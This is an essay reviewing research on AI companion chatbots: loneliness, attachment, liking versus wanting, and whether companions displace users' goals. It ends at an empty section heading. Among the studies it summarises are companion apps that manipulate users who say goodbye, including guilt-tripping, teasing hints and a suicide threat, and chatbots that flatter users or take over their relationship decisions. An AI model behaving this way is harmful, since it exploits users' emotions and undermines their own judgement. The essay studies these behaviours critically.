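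Fewer studies are experiments. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes one in which people who chatted with a warm chatbot felt a greater sense of belonging than those who chatted with a less personal version. Belonging is close to relatedness, but the researchers measured it just after the chat, when we would expect it to be highest.

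A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people either chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with other people. If talking to a companion satisfied the need for relatedness as well as spending time with a friend, we might expect three weeks of it to make people less lonely. But the researchers assigned the companion at random, and many of the people who got it may already have had enough company.

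### Present and later wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues use the three needs to describe what a good relationship with an AI would have to balance, and they set out one dilemma for each need. They call their aim socioaffective alignment, meaning that an AI serves a person's goals even as the relationship changes those goals.

Kirk and colleagues connect competence with a dilemma between a person's present and future selves. A companion that does things for Paul gives him a shallow sense of competence now, while one that made him draft the message himself would be more annoying but might leave him better able to do it next time. The dilemma for autonomy is how his choices can remain his own when the companion helps form his preferences. For relatedness, the dilemma is how to weigh the comfort of a companion against his need for human company. Kirk and colleagues worry that a companion that never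 disagrees could leave people less able to handle conflict and compromise. They also note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI, so loneliness and attachment could strengthen each other.

The conflict between now and later seems to apply to all three needs, not only to competence. Paul can feel connected tonight but less connected next year as a result. Kirk and colleagues don't say how much of one he should give up for the other. SDT doesn't settle it either, because it holds that people need relatedness but gives no way to weigh a pleasant evening now against a friendship next year.

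### Whether people can have too much of a need

Peters and colleagues call the three needs "always safe targets for design" because people cannot "overfill" on them. Nobody complains of feeling too competent or of acting too willingly, and although people can have too much unwanted socialising, they can't feel too connected. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's other claims that a game can do harm by being too satisfying and that dense satisfaction draws people into overuse.

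One reply is that Paul can't feel too connected but can spend too many evenings getting that feeling from one source, just as nobody can be too healthy but people can spend too long at the gym. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the needs are a safe target only for a designer who looks at the user's whole life. A company could make every conversation as satisfying as possible, believe that it was following the advice, and leave Paul's situation unchanged. Peters and colleagues do say that a company can't claim its product is harmless without measuring needs at the level of life, but their remark about safe targets would have been better with that condition attached.

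People who overuse a product may not be getting too much from it. Rigby and Ryan cite a survey of gamers in which those with low need satisfaction in daily life were more likely to feel that they had to play. Such compulsive play went with less enjoyment and less need satisfaction during the game. This fits the claim that nobody overfills, but need density does not easily explain it. If dense satisfaction draws people in, those who feel most compelled to play should be getting a great deal of it.

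### Feeling connected and being connected

SDT's definitions don't settle whether a companion can satisfy the need for relatedness. Rigby and Ryan define it as the need to feel meaningfully connected to others, and respected and valued by them. If the feeling is enough, a companion can provide it. But the definition also refers to others, and Peters and colleagues distinguish genuine relatedness from "the mere semblance of connection". Ballou and colleagues include valuing other people in return. Paul may value his companion, but it won't suffer if he forgets to ask how it is, and he can't give it practical help.

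On the other side, Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI gets its significance from the user's perception of it, and that it hardly matters whether the AI reciprocates. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found through interviews and a survey that users of Replika and ChatGPT could form deep attachments to the chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) argues that whether an AI satisfies the need for relatedness depends on how the user understands the relationship.

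Kirk and colleagues' argument gives good reason to think that these relationships affect people, but weaker reason to think that they satisfy a need, because a relationship can affect someone strongly without benefiting them. Kirk and colleagues claim only that companions may satisfy the need for relatedness "in some ways".

The theory does suggest a test. Peters and colleagues count something as a basic need only if satisfying it helps people to flourish, so asking Paul how connected he feels as he says goodnight isn't enough. If the conversations satisfy his need for relatedness, he should be doing better after several months, including on days when he doesn't use the companion. If they only ease his loneliness, it should return soon after he stops. Rigby and Ryan worry that entertainment may too often be "the mental equivalent of sugared soft drinks", which reduce hunger without providing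 much nourishment.

There is not yet enough evidence to say which description fits companions better. In the survey *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, users who depended more on AI for companionship tended to be lonelier. This could be because the AI soothed them without meeting the need, or because lonelier people came to depend on it more and it helped them a little.

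Suppose Paul's evenings with the companion satisfied his need for relatedness as well as his friends ever did. He would still want his friends back, because the goal he endorses is about them in particular, while anyone who makes him feel connected can satisfy the need. SDT could capture this loss as lower autonomy, since autonomy in life as a whole includes acting on one's own goals. But his autonomy score would fall only if he noticed that he had stopped acting on his goals.

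## Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Paul looks forward to his evenings with the companion, but he may not enjoy them much. People can look forward to something that no longer gives them much pleasure, as many do when they pick up their phones. If something similar keeps people talking to companions, the difference between enjoying and valuing explains less than it seemed to.

### Liking and wanting

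In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish the pleasure something gives from the drive to get it. They call the pleasure liking and the drive "wanting", in quotation marks because the drive can move people who are not aware of any desire. In one study they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

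Liking and wanting can change independently because they depend on different processes in the brain. In early experiments, researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, in the reward circuits of rats. The rats stopped seeking food, but when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats still made the facial expressions rats make at tastes they like. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting but not for liking.

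They use this difference between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, so wanting grows while liking falls or stays the same. A study that followed drinkers for ten years found that those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it about as much as before. So even if Paul enjoys his evenings, his drive to have them could still be growing.

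Wanting also differs from the distress of going without. An older theory held that people with addictions keep taking drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

They developed the theory for drugs, and now believe that some people develop a similar sensitivity to gambling, food or sex. They estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, so if companions can have this effect, we should expect it in a minority of users. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a large study of how people use companions, reports harms that resemble signs of behavioural addiction, including deep attachment and using the companion to change one's mood. But people also become attached to friends and turn to them for comfort, so these signs are weak evidence of addiction.

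### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to AI. The participants, 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and race, talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

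The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. To make the versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished relationship-seeking replies from distant ones, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. In tests, users who asked the chatbot to change its manner had much less effect than they did when the researchers had set that manner with written instructions.

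The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version. They also randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy. For half of the participants, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

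After every conversation, the researchers asked participants to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. The relationship-seeking versions lost only about 3 points over the month, and participants never found them more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones.

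To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

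Two other results suggest that people became attached. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. People who had used a relationship-seeking version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

The researchers then classified participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

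| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, whom Kirk and colleagues describe as showing signals of dependency. But wanting rose in 68.2% of all participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together.

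Random assignment provides better evidence that relationship-seeking matters. Using a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one increased the share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less by an estimated 4 percentage points, or about one additional person in every 23. The estimated increase was about 9 points, or one in every 11, when comparing relationship-seeking versions that discussed emotional topics with relationship-avoiding versions that discussed politics. The main classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so someone whose liking had fallen slightly counted the same as someone who had come to dislike the chatbot.

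### Sadness at parting and the drive to return

Feeling sad that a conversation is over is closer to the distress of going without than to wanting another conversation, and Robinson and Berridge distinguish that distress from wanting. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the increase may reflect the coming loss rather than a stronger desire to use it. The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting, but it records what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do.

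The trial's design also made wanting hard to observe. Participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule and earned £12 an hour, so they couldn't show a growing desire for it by using it at other times, and those who had lost interest still had a reason to turn up. Apart from the choice to say goodbye, the main evidence is self-reports. A more capable companion than Llama-3.1-70B might also stay appealing for longer.

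In the largest group, liking and wanting rose together, so enjoyment can still explain why those users would come back. For the average user of a relationship-seeking version, liking declined but did not disappear. The trial is therefore better evidence that attachment can grow while enjoyment declines slightly than that people keep using a companion they don't enjoy.

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking versions did no better than relationship-avoiding ones on emotional health, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all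 but a small effect over the month.

People felt better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, though this benefit also shrank. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. This comparison is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm.

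Participants felt about 10 points better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, but their social health didn't improve to match. We would expect this if the conversations eased the need for relatedness without meeting it. But the dose was small, and talking to a new colleague for five minutes a day might not make anyone measurably less lonely within a month either.

### Keeping people after they say goodbye

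In the trial, the researchers decided when conversations ended, but commercial apps can try to talk users out of ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied what companion apps do when somebody tries to leave.

The researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the overall rate to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

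The audit does not show what causes this behaviour. Training a companion on whether users reply could encourage it, but so could a developer's written instructions. Chai, whose developer has described training its chatbot for engagement, had the lowest rate of this behaviour among the five companions.

The researchers then tested the replies in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

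| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| A protest that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

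The headline result, an increase of up to 14 times in engagement after the goodbye, is based on the number of messages people sent after the hint. The hint kept them in the conversation about 80 seconds longer. Some of the extra messages were almost inevitable, because people had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how angry, curious or guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and whether they had thought continuing would be fun. They then tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not for the extra time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the extra engagement.

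A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives stronger evidence about enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so it did not keep people talking by making the conversation seem more enjoyable. It worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

Curious people tended to expect more enjoyment, with a correlation of 0.74, so curiosity and expected enjoyment are hard to separate in any one person. The experiments also explain only why people stay another minute or two after deciding to leave. They can't show why anyone opens a companion app in the first place, because the participants were paid to be there.

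Many people seem to have stayed a little longer because they did not want to be rude, and this may have mattered more than any of the feelings the researchers measured. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of the people in them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, while 15% objected.

### Guilt in longer relationships

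De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little in a single conversation with a stranger. It may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats.

One user told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another user's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, and she repeatedly swore that she did. A third user had decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed the support. She said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything".

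These accounts suggest that guilt, or something close to it, can keep people in a relationship with a companion, even though guilt had no detectable effect after 15 minutes. They can't show how often this happens. Some of the 16 had posted publicly about their experiences, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to post. Guilt can also drive users away. One companion threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it, which left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

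Companions can also appeal to people because they remove guilt. Users quoted in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued being able to talk without feeling like a burden. Paul might well feel bad about calling a friend at eleven at night to complain about work, but he doesn't have that worry with the companion.

### Which of these motives the theory covers

SDT explains guilt most easily. Staying up because the companion seems hurt is introjected motivation, which the theory predicts will be fragile. Consistent with this prediction, the companion's plea that it needed the user raised ratings of intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70, although the plea kept people talking for less time than any other manipulative reply.

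Anger is harder to explain with SDT. The theory holds that people resent attempts to control them, which can explain the anger, but we would then expect them to leave. Most of those who stayed were trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues explain the angry messages by reactance, an older idea in psychology that people who feel their freedom is under threat act to restore it. Someone who types "You can't stop me" is asserting his autonomy, but the app records another message. Reactance explains his reply more directly than SDT does.

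Curiosity is harder to classify, because SDT defines intrinsic motivation by interest as well as enjoyment. A person who stays to hear one more thing may count as intrinsically motivated, in which case the finding that enjoyment played no part does not rule out intrinsic motivation. But if Paul says goodnight and the companion then hints that it has something to tell him, he is interested only because it has withheld something. He may feel tricked if it turns out to be "sleep well". It would be useful to ask people afterwards whether they were glad they had stayed, but the researchers asked only how they felt when the reply appeared.

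This sort of curiosity may be closer to wanting. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a signal more attractive when food follows it half the time than when food always follows it. An unfinished remark might attract people in a similar way, though this is a guess based on animal research. Curiosity can also keep people talking to chatbots that aren't companions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who compulsively ask one open-ended question after another. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the farewell research, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking once they sense an intent to manipulate them.

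SDT's usual terms don't cover wanting without liking. The theory sorts motives by people's reasons for acting, but a person can want something without having a reason they would give. Someone who returns to a companion every night without enjoying it, valuing it or feeling guilty fits none of the types well. Amotivation is perhaps the closest, but it means having little drive to act, and this person has a strong one. SDT can describe such a person as not acting autonomously, and can perhaps attribute their vulnerability to unmet needs, but explaining what drives them requires another theory.

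The distinction between liking and wanting also makes sense of a result that need density could not easily explain: gamers who felt they had to play enjoyed it less. If wanting can grow without liking, a player can feel compelled to play a game while getting little pleasure from it.

### Engagement without more pleasure

The argument about displacement assumed that tuning for engagement tends to make a companion more enjoyable. The trial supports this for early conversations, when the relationship-seeking versions had their greatest advantage. It also suggests that tuning for enjoyment can increase attachment, because people liked a moderately relationship-seeking version best and the same version produced the most attachment. A company that chose this version for its early appeal would also get the attachment, which might last after some of the appeal had worn off. When the researchers scored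 100 language models, the typical one released in 2025 fell about halfway between the unmodified Llama and this version.

The farewell experiments show that a company can also increase engagement without adding pleasure. The hint about one more thing kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to give up the app. A company tracking both session length and lost users would see session length improve and would probably see no warning in the number of users it lost.

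The premise should therefore be that tuning for engagement makes people use a companion more, by whatever means work. Pleasure is one of those means, and for many users it may be the main one. This premise makes displacement easier to explain in one respect, because Paul no longer has to enjoy the companion as much in the fifth month as he did in the first. But it leaves less for SDT to explain, since the contrast between enjoying and valuing applies only to users who stay because they enjoy the companion.

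Paul could note how he feels at six o'clock, when he is looking forward to picking up his phone, and again at eleven, when he has put it down. If he often finds that he didn't much enjoy the evening and wouldn't have chosen it on reflection, but opens the app again the next night, neither enjoyment nor endorsement is keeping him there.

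## Whether companions take the place of users' other aims

A user could open a companion app every night, whether from enjoyment, habit or craving, and still see friends as much as they would have without it. To find out whether the app has displaced the user's aim of seeing friends, researchers would have to know what the user wanted at the start, and compare what they have done since with what they would have done without the app. Hardly any studies come close to this. Most measure loneliness or time spent with others, and many of the results are correlations with several possible explanations.

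### Time with other people

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked.

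In all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to end up lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. This may not be displacement, because the researchers did not assign how long people used it each day, and those who had fewer people to see may have chatted more. The researchers did assign conversation topics and whether people used voice or text, and these had mixed effects. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to depend on the chatbot less. Voice seemed better than text for both loneliness and dependence, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether they would have seen more of other people without it.

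OpenAI helped run the trial and published a second account of it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which also reports an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If Paul is one of them, we can learn little about him from an average over a thousand people who are mostly unlike him.

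Other trials did include people who had no companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the three-week trial of Replika, found that ten minutes a day with the companion made no overall difference to people's relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends, but the effect could have been good or bad. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues likewise found no measurable difference in social health between people with a warm chatbot and people with a cold one.

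These doses are small. Ten minutes a day is 70 minutes a week, which most people could take from television, whereas three two-hour evenings would take six hours of Paul's week. The trials suggest that light use of a companion does not crowd out other people, at least within a month, but they do not show what happens with heavy use.

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce contact between people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

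Few of these people used ChatGPT as Paul uses his companion, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. When Zhao and colleagues asked what had changed, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI, and turning their attention to social life. If Paul's boiler breaks and a chatbot tells him how to fix it, he loses a comfortable reason to call an old friend who is good with boilers. The chatbot's convenience is enough to cause this even if he doesn't enjoy the exchange, so this explanation doesn't involve the contrast between enjoying and valuing.

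Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give something up may look for signs that it did them good. A longer break from any absorbing screen use might also have had a similar effect. But the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people had gone back to AI (estimate −0.16, p = 0.02). If the benefit had come only from the free time, we would expect it to fade once they resumed. The lasting difference makes more sense if some of them had got back in touch with people and stayed in touch.

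### Relief from loneliness

Companions can also make people feel less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another study, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after the conversations. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard, and people underestimated how much the companion would help.

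A trial at the University of British Columbia had a different result. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that Li, Dunn and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

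The two findings are compatible if a conversation with a companion lifts people's mood for an evening without changing their general level of loneliness. The students' human partners also had an advantage over any chatbot, because two first-years who get on by text can meet for lunch. But students who used the companion did not end up lonelier than those who kept a journal, so the trial does not support the idea that two weeks with a companion isolates people.

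Relief from loneliness might keep Paul from calling a friend, or it might make it easier for him to call. To tell which happens, researchers would need to record what people do after they feel better, and they have seldom done so.

Some users say their companion helped them connect with other people. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. About three times as many said the app had stimulated their contact with people as said it had displaced that contact. The students had chosen to keep using the app and were judging its effects on themselves, but the researchers did ask them directly about displacement. In the Reddit discussions that Huang and colleagues analysed, users turned to chatbots alongside friends and therapists as well as in place of them.

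Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that emotionally intelligent companions may improve users' mental health while harming their relationships with people. Petrova also reports that both effects are stronger when the companion appears in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the user's surroundings. We would expect this pattern if the companion relieved the feeling that used to prompt users to see their friends.

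### Lonely people may seek out companions

Surveys often find that people who use companions are lonelier than people who don't. Displacement could explain this, but the loneliness may also have come first. Paul downloaded the app because he had moved to a new city and had nobody to see, so a survey in his first week would have recorded a lonely companion user before the companion had any effect on his loneliness.

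Most of the correlations fit this reading at least as well as they fit displacement. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The research covered more than 1,000 Character.AI users (PhillyVoice, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds*, 2026). Having few friends could lead people both to feel low and to seek support from a machine, though both headlines suggest that the companions may be to blame.

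The Gallup survey of young people, which had 15,925 participants according to Век's Russian report *Исследование* (2026), also found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend. Gault reports that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. They did find that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships, online or in person. Such a lack of relationships probably begins well before a young person starts using an AI companion.

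Two other results from the survey make wholesale replacement unlikely. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used a companion, they would account for only 7 of the 33 percentage points, so nearly four in five companion users must have had one. They may still have seen less of that friend because of the companion. Six in ten of the young people said they often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and for many of them, time with a companion may replace time spent scrolling.

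Following people over time is a better way to separate the two readings. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how researchers there compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people. Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison groups account for some differences between people who take up a companion and people who don't, but they can't easily account for why people take one up. In 18 interviews, companion users often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Someone whose partner has just left may write sadder posts for months with or without Replika.

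Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) is the most useful study of whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. It followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and answered the survey four times. This let the researchers check whether a rise in chatbot use came before or after a rise in loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) adds that the researchers tracked events such as break-ups and moves, which could have caused both.

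The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company later felt lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. So the better measure supports the rival reading, that people turn to chatbots because they feel disconnected, and the evidence that companions increase loneliness comes from one question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A slow change that nobody recorded as a life event, such as friends drifting apart, could also raise chatbot use first and loneliness later.

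These results suggest that much of the correlation between companion use and loneliness exists because lonely people seek companions. But companions could still leave those people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Suppose people who move to a new city usually become less lonely over their first year as they get to know others. If Paul is as lonely in December as he was in January, a survey will show no change, even though he might have become less lonely without the companion. Likewise, if his loneliness rises while he uses the companion, it might have risen further without it. Displacement depends on how he would have fared without the companion, so it can happen even to people who were lonely from the start.

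### Handing over judgement

A companion might also weaken someone's commitment to a goal by changing how they see the people involved. Suppose Paul does write to a friend, hears nothing for four days, and asks his companion what the silence means. If it replies that the friend clearly isn't making an effort, Paul may give up on the friendship because of a guess that the companion stated as fact.

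Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for exchanges of this sort in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often an AI leads people to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers had language models rate each conversation's potential to have these effects, for instance when a user kept asking the AI to decide who was in the wrong.

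Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. When Claude gave people a distorted picture, it was most often of what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and usually came from agreeing with what the user already suspected. In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

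Asking for help with a message doesn't necessarily take anything away from the user. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can defer to others for good reasons, and someone who struggles with words may express himself better with help. The rating shows only that the conversation could have gone wrong. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they could not tell what happened to the relationship afterwards.

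Experiments give firmer evidence that agreement can change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Those who got a flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

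The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the best experimental evidence for a loss of commitment. It is also worrying, because people preferred the flattering version that made them less willing to make up, which gives companies an incentive to offer it. But a person can have good reason not to make up, and the experiment measured intentions shortly after the conversation, so some people may have apologised later anyway. Flattery also works here by changing what people believe about a quarrel. SDT would predict that people enjoy being told they are right, but SDT isn't needed to explain why someone who thinks he did nothing wrong sees no reason to apologise.

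### What people rate highly and what they regret

Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference outside the laboratory, in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average when they had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, and also when users had evidently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having made a judgement or taken an action that was not their own, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so these users had often already noticed the problem.

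In the December sample, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Many of these users had sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude drafted. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

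The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them. Training also need not pass on the users' preference in full. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite Claude to take over a decision, then picked the best of up to 32 replies using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This changed the share of replies that took over the decision very little. The reward model evidently favoured such replies less than the users' ratings would suggest, though it did little to discourage them.

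People who try to give up a companion give a better idea of what it has displaced. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for emotional support or creative play, and later described an attachment that interfered with their friendships and daily routines. Some had quit and relapsed several times. Sharma and colleagues also found users who kept returning to Claude for instructions after saying they would act independently.

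These teenagers judged their use against things they cared about, so their posts are better evidence about endorsed goals than a loneliness score is. The posts can't show how common the problem is, because contented users have no reason to write about quitting. Some of the teenagers stopped overusing chatbots, often after they thought about the harm it was doing or went back to seeing people in person. The cases where seeing people helped suggest that a lack of company had kept these teenagers using the chatbot, as the rival reading would predict, and that friends can also displace a chatbot.

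### What researchers asked about goals

The table lists the main studies and whether users' own goals appear in the results.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Users' own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Phang and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use | Not among the trial's outcomes |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Social health and relationships | Only how much people wanted to connect with others |
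| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness and contact with people | None reported, though people described what they did instead of using AI |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, SmarterArticles | Loneliness | None reported |
| Folk and Dunn | Chatbot use, loneliness and social connection | None reported |
| Stanford HAI, Aalto University | Well-being, or signs of distress in posts | None reported, though interviewees explained why they started |
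| Gault, on the Gallup survey | Friendships, loneliness and AI use | None reported |
| Sharma and colleagues | Ceded judgement and action, and ratings | Inferred from regret |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a quarrel | An intention, without asking if people would stand by it later |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Teenagers' posts about overuse | Mentioned by some users unprompted |

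None of these studies recorded people's goals before they started using a companion and then checked whether they had pursued those goals. The studies therefore did not directly measure whether companions displace goals that users endorse, and measures of loneliness and social contact are poor substitutes. If a user gave up evening classes to talk to a companion but saw her friends as often as before, almost none of these studies would have detected the change.

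## Measuring what users endorse and designing companions for it

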